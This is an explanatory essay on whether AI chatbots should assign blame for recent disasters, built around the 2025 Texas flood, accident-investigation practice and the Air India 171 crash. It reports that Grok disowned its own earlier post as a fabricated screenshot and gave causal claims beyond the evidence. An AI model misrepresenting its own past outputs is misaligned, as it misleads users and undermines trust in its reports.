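# Whether AI systems should assign blame for disasters that have just happened

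## What it means to blame something for a disaster

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok answer questions about current events. After a flood, a plane crash or a large power failure, many of those questions are about what caused it and whose fault it was. People tend to ask them in the first hours or days, before any competent inquiry or study has settled the causes. A disaster or major failure at this stage may be called a fresh catastrophe. Developers can train a model to answer such questions outright, to hedge or to decline, and people disagree about which it should do.

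The flood that struck central Texas on 4 July 2025 is a useful first case because two well-known chatbots gave opposite answers about it within a week, and official inquiries have since examined much of what happened.

### The flood and the chatbots

Before dawn that Friday, the Guadalupe River rose through Kerr County, a hilly area north-west of San Antonio with nineteen summer camps. The river at Hunt, a small community, was nearing 10 feet at about 3 a.m. and crested at 37.52 feet at 5:10 a.m., according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The flood killed at least 135 people across the region, 117 of them in Kerr County. Camp Mystic, a girls' camp a few miles upstream of Hunt, lost 25 campers, two counsellors and its co-executive director, Dick Eastland.

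People began arguing about federal staffing almost at once. Earlier that year the Trump administration had cut staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), including the National Weather Service, which forecasts floods and issues warnings. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led at the time, had pressed for the cuts. Musk also owns xAI and X, the social network where Grok replies to users in public.

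On Saturday 5 July, X users asked Grok whom to blame. One reply began with "Yes" and said Trump's cuts had reduced funding by about 30% and staff by 17%, impaired forecasts and contributed to inadequate alerts. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Robot Blames Trump and Its Own Creator* collected other replies, including one that said the cuts were "underestimating rainfall by 50% and delaying alerts" and ended with "Facts over feelings". Users objected, and some called the chatbot "woke". Grok then said the screenshot of its first answer was fabricated, repeated both percentages, and added, "No evidence directly ties cuts to deaths yet". The following Wednesday, ChatGPT answered no to a yes-or-no question about whether the staffing cuts had led to the deaths. It wrote that the claim "doesn't hold up under scrutiny" and cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact and the Associated Press.

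Grok's numbers came from real figures. *Texas floods fact-check* (Sherman, Moore and Jacobson, 2025), written for PolitiFact, reported that the weather service had lost about 600 people, which a union official put at 17% of its staff. For the funding figure, Grok seems to have presented a proposed cut as one already made. The White House had proposed cutting NOAA's budget by about 28% in the next fiscal year, but Congress had not voted on it, and the same proposal would have raised the weather service's own budget by 6.7%.

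The complaint about rainfall also had a source. OPB (2025) reported that on the day of the flood W. Nim Kidd, the head of emergency management in Texas, told reporters that Wednesday's forecast had been for four to eight inches in the Hill Country, and that no forecast had predicted the amount of rain that fell. But nobody had shown that the cuts caused the low forecast. An ordinary explanation was that local rain is hard to forecast with any number of staff. Scientific American's *AI Couldn't Forecast the Texas Floods* reported that high-resolution local models had done best on the storm, while global models and AI weather models had done much worse.

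ChatGPT's answer of no was closer to the truth, but it also went further than that week's evidence supported. Sherman and colleagues had rated "Mostly False" a claim that the administration had "defunded" the two agencies. They did not rule on whether vacancies had weakened the warnings, so if ChatGPT was relying on their PolitiFact item, it supported a narrower answer than a flat denial. Komar and Dirks, writing for the ratings company NewsGuard, did call the staffing claim false, relying on meteorologists who thought the forecasts were as good as the data allowed. Those opinions were informed, but no inquiry had yet examined the duty rosters or call logs.

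### How a model gets news of a recent event

A language model's built-in knowledge stops at the date when its developers finished gathering training text, and it does not change until they train the model again. A model that finished training in the spring of 2025 might contain a good deal of information about the Guadalupe River and the staff cuts, but none about the flood. Without other help, it can only reply that it has no information about the event or give an answer that sounds right because it resembles accounts of older disasters.

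Chatbots get round this by searching. The model, or the software around it, turns the user's question into a query, and a search engine returns pages or snippets. The software copies that text into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes an answer based on both. Grok can use posts from X in the same way.

An AI system's answer about a new disaster can be little better than what people have published by then, and it depends on which of that material the search returns. On 5 July 2025, the available material included Kidd's complaint, press reports of unfilled jobs at Texas forecast offices and many angry social media posts. The wording of the question also affects the results, since a user who asks whether the cuts caused the deaths will mostly retrieve pages about the cuts. A model also doesn't have to look up what it wrote an hour earlier, which may be why Grok disowned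 its own post when it replied to a hostile prompt.

### Cause, condition and the road not taken

A causal claim is a statement that something brought about an event, or made it more likely or worse. The usual way to test one is to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. Philosophers call that imagined alternative the counterfactual.

The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) states that about an inch of water covered the road by the cabins shortly after 3 a.m. The committees concluded that if the camp's leaders had told every camper to leave on foot then or earlier, all of them would have had "ample time" to reach safe ground. This reasoning changes only the order to leave and keeps the rain, the river and the darkness as they were. It is persuasive because the committees knew the depth of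 the water and had mapped the distances between buildings, and because some groups did walk out later, when the water was deeper.

The same test is much harder to apply to the staff cuts. It first requires deciding what staffing would have been without them. The local forecast office had six vacancies among its 27 posts, but three dated from before January 2025, so the right comparison is with an office three people short. Comparing it with a fully staffed office would blame the cuts for shortages that already existed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General told Senator Chuck Schumer in July 2025 that its annual reports had flagged persistent workforce problems at the weather service since fiscal 2023.

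A cause is necessary if the event would not have happened without it, and sufficient if its presence guaranteed the event. Extreme rain was necessary for the Camp Mystic deaths but hardly sufficient. In July 1932 the river at Hunt reached 36.6 feet, within a foot of the 2025 crest, and washed away at least three of the camp's cabins, but the director sent the girls out the back door of the dining hall and up a hill. That flood came at lunchtime, which is a large difference, but it shows that a river that high need not drown campers.

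Few disasters have a single sufficient cause. Usually several conditions together were enough, and each one that made the event likelier or worse is a contributing factor. The immediate cause is the last physical or human step before the failure. For the girls in the cabin called Bubble Inn, it was in all likelihood the river sweeping away the vehicle Dick Eastland had loaded them into. The absence of an evacuation plan came earlier, and an answer that names only the immediate cause leaves it out.

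The counterfactual test is known to give the wrong answer when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Forecasters called Kerr County's emergency coordinator at 3:39 a.m. and 4:42 a.m., but the coordinator was ill and asleep and had left no delegate on watch. They got through at 6:19 a.m. Suppose a prompt answer would have changed nothing at the camp, because the camp had no plan to act on, and a good plan would have failed without the county urging the camp to act. Then fixing either failure alone would have saved nobody, so neither counts as a cause under the test, which cannot be right. This is one reason why investigators speak of contributing factors and why many careful causal claims are about likelihood.

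Disaster researchers divide the conditions another way. The hazard is the physical event, here the rain and the flood wave. Exposure is who and what lay in its path, here hundreds of girls at a riverside camp, some of them in low-lying cabins. Vulnerability is how easily they could be harmed, and at Camp Mystic that included young children being asleep, a ban on phones in the cabins and a written plan for everyone to shelter in place. The division is useful because possible causes affect different conditions. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2025), a survey of the coverage, notes that Kerr County refused in 2017 to pay for an outdoor flood-warning system. That decision affected vulnerability, whereas a warming climate affects the hazard.

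### Five claims in one question

When people ask what or who was to blame for a disaster, as in "Did the cuts cause the deaths?", they may be asking any of five questions. Evidence that would answer one can be useless for another.

| Claim | Texas example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical mechanism | Storms full of tropical moisture stalled over steep ground | Radar, rain gauges, river levels |
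| Contribution of a climate trend | Warming made the rain heavier | A comparison of such storms in today's climate and a cooler one |
| Effect of a policy | Staff cuts weakened the warnings | Rosters, logs, and a defensible account of the same night without the cuts |
| Fault of a person or office | The camp's directors should have moved the girls earlier | A duty, what they knew, what they could have done |
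| Legal liability | The camp owes damages, or someone committed a crime | A court's finding under a legal standard of proof |

The physical mechanism was clear within days. A slow-moving weather system drew moisture from the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry, and the hills forced the moist air upward, forming very large storm clouds. Parts of the county received five to ten inches of rain in three to six hours, which ran quickly off the thin soils of the steep slopes into the creeks. Forecasters had expected some of this. Kerr County Lead, a local news outlet, reported that at 7:10 p.m. on 3 July a meteorologist at the national Weather Prediction Center warned colleagues in Texas of "back-building and training thunderstorms", which keep forming behind one another and pass over the same ground.

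A company had seeded two clouds in the region a few days before the flood, and posts with millions of views falsely suggested that this had triggered it. Seeding can add perhaps 20% to the rain from an existing cloud, as a Texas television meteorologist explained in a post that Carbon Brief quoted, but it cannot create a storm. Grok correctly rejected the rumour. The contrast with its other answers is less surprising than it looks, because general physics was enough to rule out cloud seeding but could not show who was on shift at the forecast office.

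There was good reason to expect climate change to make such rain heavier, but only weak evidence that it had done so in this case. Air can hold about 7% more moisture for each degree Celsius of warming. Event attribution is the study of how far climate change altered the likelihood or strength of a particular weather event, and one rapid attribution group, ClimaMeter, published an analysis within days. Its researchers looked for past weather patterns like the one over Texas and found that such patterns now bring up to 7% more rain than they used to. They had low confidence in the robustness of this result because so unusual a pattern had few precedents. Even a firm figure would describe only the rain, while the number of deaths also depended on the river, the warning system and where the cabins stood.

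Grok affirmed the policy claim and ChatGPT denied it. The best evidence on it came nine months later, in April 2026, from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Three of the six vacancies at the local forecast office had opened in May 2025, when staff took the administration's incentives to leave. None of those three posts was for a regular shift forecaster; the two missing shift forecasters had left in 2024. On the night of the disaster, the lead meteorologist kept two colleagues on after their shifts ended, and two lead meteorologists worked from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. Both told the reviewers that this staffing had been enough. Staff at the office said that the vacancies had not affected their forecasts, alerts or support for the county.

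The forecast office had issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July. Its flash flood warning reached phones at 1:14 a.m. the next day, 106 minutes before the river at Hunt reached flood stage. Komar and Dirks had estimated that the river's rapid rise came about four hours after the warning, which is much too long for Hunt. At Kerrville, less than ten miles downstream, the lead time was 26 minutes, against a target of 65. NOAA objected that the target is an average over all flash flood warnings and does not apply to single events. The inspector general's office replied that an average doesn't show how little notice one town had.

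This evidence counts a fair amount against the policy claim, but the testimony comes from people describing their own work, and the reviewers set out to record what the weather service did. They did not judge whether the warnings were sufficient or try to work out how the night would have gone with the three posts filled. One reason to still suspect the cuts is that the post of warning coordination meteorologist was vacant. Its holder is the office's main link with local officials, and contact with those officials is what broke down. But the post had been empty for only about two months, other staff had emailed briefings to the county and other partners, and a new coordinator would have been phoning the same official, who was asleep. The cuts seem to have had little or no effect at Camp Mystic, where the warning came well before the water. Nobody has shown whether they made a difference in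 Kerrville.

Politicians have read the same findings to suit themselves. Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had asked for the review and told Scripps News that it "confirmed what we feared" (*NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*). The review did confirm the vacancies, but the staff's testimony suggested that the vacancies had not caused the harm he feared that night.

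### From cause to blame

Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault for an outcome, and it requires a broken duty or norm as well as a cause. Nobody blames the rain that helped to kill 135 people, because rain has no duties. A person can also fail in a duty without causing the harm. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees judged that Kerr County officials "effectively" disregarded the state's alerts before the storm. That is a failure of duty whether or not a more alert county could have saved anyone at the camp.

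The committees found both parts at Camp Mystic. Texas required youth camps to have written procedures for evacuating each occupied building and to train their staff in them. Camp Mystic had none for its cabins, and it had not given staff and counsellors any responsibilities in an evacuation. *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) reports that Michael Massengale, one of the two investigators the legislature hired, called the lack of assigned responsibilities "a fatal error". At about 2:30 a.m. counsellors from the cabins nearest the river ran to the office to report water coming in. Dick Eastland and his son Edward judged that the water was running off a hillside, drove the counsellors back and told them to put down towels. The evacuation began half an hour later, and three men carried it out with vehicles. Nobody used the public address system,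 and at least 39 adults on that side of the camp had no assigned part in an evacuation. Casey Garrett, the other investigator, had told a hearing in April 2026 that the counsellors could not carry out a safe evacuation plan because there was none, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Hindsight makes such a sequence look clearer than it was at the time, and Dick Eastland died trying to get girls out. But false alarms are probably not an excuse. The weather service had issued only two flash flood warnings for the camp during camp seasons since late 2007, so people there were unlikely to take a third less seriously. Under the committees' findings, some of the fault also lies outside the camp, because state inspectors had passed it.

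The committees declined to go further and determine liability. Their preface leaves questions of governmental, corporate and individual responsibility to the civil disputes, which have moved slowly. By June 2026 the camp faced five wrongful death suits, which it wanted to settle by private arbitration (Kailey Hunt, *Parents of girls who died at Camp Mystic*, 2026). Its bankruptcy filing that month halted the suits until October, when a judge let them resume (Hunt, *Bankruptcy judge lifts pause on wrongful death lawsuits against Camp Mystic*, 2026). On 9 November the parents of an eight-year-old who died filed another suit, alleging gross negligence (Kite, *Parents of 8-year-old girl killed in Camp Mystic flood*, 2026).

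A criminal case also requires evidence about a person's state of mind. In September 2026 investigators searched the owners' electronic communications for evidence of manslaughter, negligent homicide or child abandonment, and no charges had been filed as of 22 September, according to WPLG's *Texas investigators seek evidence of manslaughter, other crimes in 27 flood deaths* (2026). The Texas Rangers, the state's investigative police, say that adults at the camp were "aware of and consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death", as quoted in Gray's *Texas Rangers say Camp Mystic adults disregarded risk of death to campers* (2026). That wording means that someone knew of the danger and went ahead regardless, whereas the committees found that the Eastlands perceived no flood risk to the cabins after the 1:14 a.m. warning. Both accounts can be true of different people or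 different moments that night, and a prosecutor would have to show who knew of the danger and when.

The users who asked Grok whom to blame were asking about fault. Grok answered with a claim about the effect of a policy, and its only evidence was two percentages and a complaint about a forecast. Most of what the inquiries later established concerned a camp and a county, which a yes-or-no question about federal cuts did not cover.

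### Four ways to answer

A model facing the same question on 5 July 2025, with the same thin material, could have taken any of four positions.

- It should wait for the investigators, giving the established facts in the meantime and declining to name a cause until a competent inquiry has reported.
- It should give a measured estimate straight away, stating how likely or how large each contribution is and how sure anyone can be of it.
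- It should name responsible decisions early, because attention fades and those who made the decisions gain from delay.
- It should report who is blaming whom, and on what grounds, without adding a verdict of its own.

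## The case for waiting for the investigators

People who want AI systems to wait can point to air accident investigators, who for months after a crash refuse to say what caused it. Investigators have the wreckage, the flight recorders and the witnesses. If they can't yet name a cause, a chatbot that depends on published accounts is unlikely to know one. A model that followed their example on the weekend of the Texas flood would have given the height of the river and the times of the warnings, and added that nobody had yet examined whether the vacancies mattered.

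### Investigation without blame

Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a 1944 treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may take part.

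Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau states in *Objective of Investigation* that it does not work "to apportion blame or liability" and that any proceedings that do so must be separate. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has the same rule, and says in *AAIB publications* that it is inappropriate to use its reports to assign fault.

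Investigators still look for causes. Annex 13 defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and adds that identifying them does not imply fault. It defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The annex leaves blame to courts, employers and regulators, who have their own procedures and standards of proof.

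The deadlines are loose. Under the annex, a final report should appear "as soon as possible and, if possible, within twelve months", as quoted by the Indian news site The Wire (2026). A government that misses that date must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, detailing its progress and any safety issues. The preliminary report is due within 30 days, but the government in charge may keep it confidential, according to an earlier article in The Wire.

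### From launch to vote

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency for transport accidents, investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 60 accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. In *The Investigative Process*, the agency describes the same sequence for all of them and says it tries to finish within 12 to 24 months.

After a major accident the agency sends a "go-team" of specialists, who usually stay at the site for four to ten days. Each specialist leads a group that gathers facts in one field, such as engines, weather, maintenance records or human performance. If the crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI or the local police take over.

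These groups also include outsiders. Under the party system, the NTSB invites the airline, the manufacturers, the unions and others to provide experts, who often know the equipment better than the agency's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, is by law a party to every aviation investigation. The parties help establish the facts, but only the NTSB analyses them and determines the cause.

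In return, the parties accept limits on what they may say publicly. At the start, the investigator in charge reads them a warning that discussing the accident with the media is "a serious infraction of NTSB rules", according to the NTSB's guide for these companies, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*. An airline may say when the aircraft last had a major inspection, but not that it had no maintenance issues relevant to the accident, because that is a judgement about cause. It may call its crew highly competent, but it should not suggest that they were unlikely to have done anything wrong. As a rule of thumb, a spokesperson may say anything they could have said the day before the accident.

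The NTSB itself releases facts more freely. One of its five members normally goes to the site and holds regular briefings to share verified facts, and the agency declines to speculate. A preliminary report, usually published after about a month, describes what happened without stating a cause. Months later the agency opens a public docket containing the groups' factual reports, interview transcripts, photographs and, after most airline crashes, a transcript of the cockpit recording. US law forbids it to publish the recording itself. Anyone can then check the evidence before the Board rules on it, and the parties may submit their own proposed findings.

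The staff analyse the evidence and draft a report. For a major accident, the five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, discuss the draft in public. They can change it, and they vote on the safety recommendations and on the probable cause, the formal finding that closes the case. A member who disagrees may file a separate statement. For smaller accidents, a senior official approves the report without a meeting.

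US law bars anyone from using any part of the Board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages from the accident. One reason is that a jury might adopt the government's opinion instead of forming its own. Another is that, under the party system, the airline and the manufacturer help to collect the facts even though they are likely defendants, while the victims' lawyers cannot take part. If the report could decide a lawsuit, the parties would have more reason to hold evidence back, and the victims could fairly complain that their opponents had helped to write it. Courts may still admit the investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about what they observed but may not give their opinion of the cause. In practice, lawyers read the Board's conclusions and hire experts to argue the same thing.

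### Why investigators hold back

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested its effect on judgements of negligence with a made-up case. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. They told a second group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed. Most of the second group judged the city negligent, although both groups had the same information about the risk before the flood. Instructions meant to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

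It would be easy to make this mistake when judging Kerr County's refusal in 2017 to pay for a flood-warning system. The refusal may have been a bad decision, but anyone judging it needs to know what the county's leaders knew about flood risk and costs in 2017, which can't be inferred from the deaths eight years later. Investigators also know the outcome, so waiting doesn't remove hindsight bias, but it gives them time to recover meeting minutes, logs and emails from before the event, which are the best check on it.

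Investigators also worry about fixing on one theory too early. People who favour an explanation tend to look for supporting evidence and stop looking elsewhere. The NTSB's separate groups partly guard against this, because each must finish its own factual report whatever the others suspect. This caution mattered after a USAir Boeing 737 rolled and dived near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing 132 people. Investigators spent four and a half years working out whether a pilot had pushed the rudder the wrong way or the rudder had malfunctioned. They concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. If they had blamed the pilots early, the same fault could have remained in other 737s.

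The other main reason for restraint is to keep witnesses candid. A mechanic who expects an inquiry to end in punishment has a motive to say little. The UK AAIB's *Witness pamphlet 2019* (2019) tells witnesses that investigators are there to determine causes and find ways to prevent similar accidents. Many countries also protect what witnesses say from publication.

Not all of these reasons apply to AI systems. A chatbot doesn't interview anyone, and a mechanic is unlikely to keep quiet because Grok blamed the airline. A chatbot's opinion also lacks the official standing that makes a premature statement by the NTSB so damaging. But hindsight and fixation affect a chatbot at least as much as they affect an investigator. It learns how the event ended in the same search it uses to find out what people knew beforehand, and if most of the pages it retrieves favour one theory, it has no separate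 group of specialists to bring it evidence for another.

### Accidents without a root cause

Theories of how accidents happen give a further reason to wait. James Reason, a British psychologist, argued in *Human Error* (1990) and later work that complex systems have several layers of defence, such as equipment, procedures, training and supervision. Every layer has weaknesses. Some are active failures, errors by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots or control-room staff. Others are latent conditions, which designers, managers and regulators may have created years before. An accident happens when weaknesses in all the layers line up. This became known as the Swiss cheese model because people often picture the layers as slices with holes.

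The Texas flood fits the Swiss cheese model of accidents quite well, since the county, the camp and the state's inspectors were separate layers of protection and each had a hole. Picking one of these as the root cause would hide the others. But one weakness of the model is that every organisation has holes, so an investigator who knows the outcome can always find some that line up.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She objects to treating an accident as a chain of failures at all, because the investigator has to choose where the chain starts, and often traces it back only as far as the person at the controls. She sees safety instead as a problem of control. Pilots, managers and regulators each try to keep some process within safe limits by giving instructions, receiving feedback, and relying on a mental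 picture of its current state. Accidents happen when an instruction is missing, wrong or late, or when the picture no longer matches reality.

On Leveson's account, the inquiry would start with the decision to send the counsellors back to their cabins. The Eastlands thought the water was running off a hillside, and given that belief the order made some sense. An investigator would then ask what information could have corrected the belief, why it didn't reach them, and who had allowed the camp to operate without a better system. Critics worry that naming so many causes lets people who behaved badly escape blame. It doesn't have to, since a court can still ask whether someone broke a duty, but it does make it hard to give a short answer to "who caused this?"

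If Reason and Leveson are right, early evidence is not only thin but also skewed towards immediate causes. Flight recorders and security cameras capture the last few seconds. Evidence about training, budgets and inspections is in files and people's memories and takes months to collect. A model that names a cause in the first week will therefore tend to pick the immediate one, which is often the act of someone who has just died. After the Texas disaster, however, Grok's early answers blamed the federal government rather than the camp or the county.

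### Facts, exclusions and urgent warnings

Investigators can identify dangers and recommend fixes before they name a cause. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the NTSB published its preliminary report. The agency called the arrangement of helicopter and jet traffic near the airport "an intolerable risk" and urged the FAA to stop helicopters from using part of a route there when jets were using certain runways. It had counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

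The NTSB had not yet decided what caused the collision, but the records of near misses were enough to show that the route was dangerous whatever had happened that night. After a flood, a model could similarly say that low-lying cabins beside a river that floods quickly are dangerous, and cite the 1932 flood, without claiming to know why the campers died.

Investigators can also rule out some causes early, and a model need not avoid rejecting a theory when the evidence against it is strong. Grok's rejection of the cloud-seeding rumour would meet this standard.

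### Air India Flight 171

The crash of Air India Flight 171 is a harder case, because the facts investigators released early seemed to implicate someone. The Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London Gatwick on 12 June 2025 and hit a medical college hostel about half a minute later. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

The AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025) came out a month later, and gave this sequence from the flight recorder:

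| Seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The aircraft reaches 180 knots, its highest speed. Immediately afterwards the fuel switches for both engines go from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart |
| 8 | An emergency turbine begins supplying hydraulic power |
| 13 | The switch for engine 1 returns to "run" |
| 17 | The switch for engine 2 returns to "run" |
| 26 | One of the pilots sends a mayday call |
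| 32 | The recording ends |

Both engines relit, but too late for the aircraft to recover. The fuel switches sit below the thrust levers, and pilots normally use them on the ground to start and stop the engines. To move one, a pilot must first pull it out against a spring-loaded lock. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The AAIB did not identify the speakers or quote their exact words. It wrote that the switches "transitioned", without saying who or what moved them.

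The investigators' findings made some other explanations less likely. The flaps were in a normal take-off position, the aircraft was within its weight limit, security footage showed no significant bird activity, and fuel from the supplies used to fill it passed tests. The investigators also disclosed evidence that the pilots might not have been at fault. In 2018 the FAA had warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged. The 787 had a similar switch, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were optional. But the AAIB recommended no action to other operators of the aircraft or its engines. This was weak evidence against a defect common to all 787s, since investigators who suspected one would have had good reason to warn operators at once.

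Many readers took the report as an accusation against the pilots. Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, noted that the investigators had drawn no conclusions and apportioned no blame. But the headline of The Fiji Times' *India finds engine switch movement and possible "pilot error"* (2025) gave a conclusion they had not reached. When a member of India's parliament asked about "premature attribution of pilot error" in the report, the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Report of AAIB* (2025) answered that the report "does not contain any conclusion".

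The Wall Street Journal went further that month, reporting that the cockpit recording indicated that the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, had cut off the fuel. The AAIB called such reporting "irresponsible" in a statement quoted in The Hitavada's *FIP slams Wall Street Journal, Reuters over AI171 crash reports, seeks apology*, and the Federation of Indian Pilots demanded an apology. The bureau explained that a preliminary report is meant to state "WHAT" happened and that the final report would give the root causes, according to The Tribune. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called the media coverage "premature and speculative", The Week (2025) reported.

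The journalists had reason to suspect that someone had moved the switches, because two locked switches had moved a second apart and one pilot seems to have thought that the other had done it. But the published evidence could not show which pilot moved them, or whether he did it on purpose. The co-pilot, Clive Kunder, was flying and the captain, Sabharwal, was monitoring, but that doesn't settle either question. The claim about Sabharwal depended on a recording that the public could not hear and on sources the newspaper did not name. Later articles examined his personal life, as The Wire describes. Hindsight does the most damage here, because ordinary troubles look like warning signs once people believe that a man has crashed his aircraft.

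Other critics accuse the AAIB of saying too little. An earlier article in The Wire objected to the unattributed cockpit exchange and argued that the bureau should have kept the whole report confidential if it wanted secrecy. The partial quotation did invite people to guess the speaker, but publishing nothing would probably not have been better. *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data* (Gajara, 2026) reports that the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a US group that suspects electrical faults, has accused the bureau of withholding maintenance records and flight data. The bureau replied that its team was examining documents it had received through a British expert.

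On the first anniversary, the AAIB issued the interim statement that Annex 13 requires and reported "significant progress". Simon Hradecky, editor of The Aviation Herald, told The Wire that the statement gave no account of progress. He contrasted it with the investigation of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators published far more than the AAIB did before they gave a final account of the cause. They issued three interim reports, the first within about a month and more than 100 pages long. One report showed that the crew had trained for unreliable speed readings only at lower altitudes, although they faced the problem at high altitude.

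Another, less solid complaint came from the head of a pilots' association, who told The Wire that investigators had formally interviewed the only surviving passenger in March 2026, more than nine months after the crash. But the AAIB had written in July 2025 that it already had his statement, so the later interview may have been a second one.

In July 2026 the government told parliament that tests had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism of the fuel switch, according to IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026). The manufacturer was still examining the complete thrust control module, which contains the switches. Mehta's *Air India AI-171 Crash* (2026) reported the same finding and the government's denial that the investigation was late. The finding makes a faulty lock a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out an electrical fault elsewhere in the module or show which pilot touched the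 switches.

The final report has been delayed repeatedly. *Air India crash final report delay expected due to unfinished engine analysis* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) attributed its failure to appear by the crash's anniversary to work on the engines. In July the AAIB told India's Supreme Court to expect a draft in October (The Pioneer, 2026, *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready*). The captain's father and a safety organisation had asked the court to supervise an independent investigation, but the judges decided to see the final report before considering anything more (Mohanty, 2026, *Final Ahmedabad crash probe report to be submitted in October*). On 18 November 2026, seventeen months after the crash and with the final report still not public, the government's lawyer told the judges that the investigation was at its "fag end" and asked for another two to three weeks (Mohanty,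 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*).

### Where waiting runs into trouble

A model that refused to discuss causes until the final report would have said nothing about the central question of the Air India crash for those seventeen months. Users would have kept reading about it elsewhere, and rumours tend to spread when officials are silent. In many cases, no final report is ever published. Lampert (2026), in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, cites an executive at IATA, the airlines' trade association, who said that final reports appear for only about half of the accidents that countries investigate under international rules.

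Defenders of waiting can reply that a model should wait for evidence on each question, not for one document that answers them all. In July 2025 it could have said that the switches moved, and in August 2026 it could have added that the lock had passed its tests. Throughout, it could have said that nobody had publicly established who or what moved the switches. This is a good reply, and it fits how investigators release information, but it gives up the simple rule. If no inquiry has reported, the model has to decide when the evidence on a question is good enough.

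The investigators' independence is a problem too. The NTSB stands outside the Department of Transportation and the FAA, so it can criticise both. The AAIB is an office of India's civil aviation ministry, which also oversees the aviation regulator, and three of the regulator's officers helped at the crash site. If weak regulation contributed to the crash, the investigators would have to criticise their colleagues. The ministry told parliament that the investigation was "fair, impartial and judicious", but it would have said so whether or not that was true. A better safeguard is that representatives of other countries take part. Annex 13 gives them 60 days to comment on the draft, and if the lead investigators reject a comment, the country that made it can ask to have it attached to the report.

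Those countries have interests, though, and sometimes their investigators disagree about the same evidence. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, killing 217 people. The NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's authorities rejected this and argued for a mechanical fault. In 1997, a SilkAir jet crashed in Indonesia with 104 people on board. Indonesian investigators said they could not determine the cause, while the NTSB thought someone in the cockpit, most likely the captain, had deliberately flown it into the ground. A rule of waiting for the investigators doesn't cover such cases. A model can report both findings and the evidence for each, so readers at least get arguments based on recorders and wreckage. But the Air India investigation could also end in disagreement, and then waiting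 would only have delayed the dispute.

Even an undisputed finding of probable cause can read as blame. The Board often attributes a crash to a pilot's "failure" to do something, such as maintain enough speed. That word implies a standard the pilot should have met, which, together with the causal claim, is most of what a judgement of fault requires. Telling readers that the Board does not assign blame will not stop them from concluding that the pilot was at fault. Investigators could reduce the problem by describing what the pilot did and listing the conditions that made it likely, as Reason and Leveson would prefer. A model that summarises a final report can make the same choice, and it should include the contributing factors because headlines usually omit them.

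The most serious problem with waiting is that most disasters have no standing, independent investigator like the NTSB. The United States had none for floods when the Guadalupe flooded, and the inquiries that followed did not settle what effect the staff cuts had. A model still waiting for an official answer in December 2026 would have told users nothing about the cuts, although the inspector general's evidence already made it less likely that they had mattered at Camp Mystic. Withholding that judgement because it was not a formal finding would have left users less informed than the evidence allowed.

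## The case for a measured answer within days: how weather attribution is calculated

People start arguing about the cause of a disaster whether or not anyone with evidence takes part. For years, when reporters asked climate scientists whether climate change was to blame for a flood or a heat wave, the scientists usually replied that nobody could attribute a single event to it. Some of them have since worked out how to answer one narrow part of the question with a number, while people are still asking it. If they can do this responsibly, it is hard to see why a chatbot should say nothing about causes until an inquiry has reported.

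The best-known group doing this work is World Weather Attribution (WWA), founded in 2014. It has published more than 100 rapid studies, often within a couple of weeks of the event. In *A protocol for vulnerability and exposure assessment in rapid extreme event attribution*, Singh, Arrighi and colleagues write that the group wants people to have its results while they still remember the disaster and are deciding how to rebuild. A better estimate two years later may come too late to affect where a town puts its new houses.

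WWA can work fast because it settled its method in advance. Peer reviewers have examined the method in separate papers, but WWA normally publishes its rapid studies before they are reviewed. Only 26 of these studies have also appeared in journals, according to World Weather Attribution's *Methods*. Heat studies are now close to routine. Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the group ran its standard analysis of a European heat wave in June 2026 before the heat wave ended.

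### Two simulated climates

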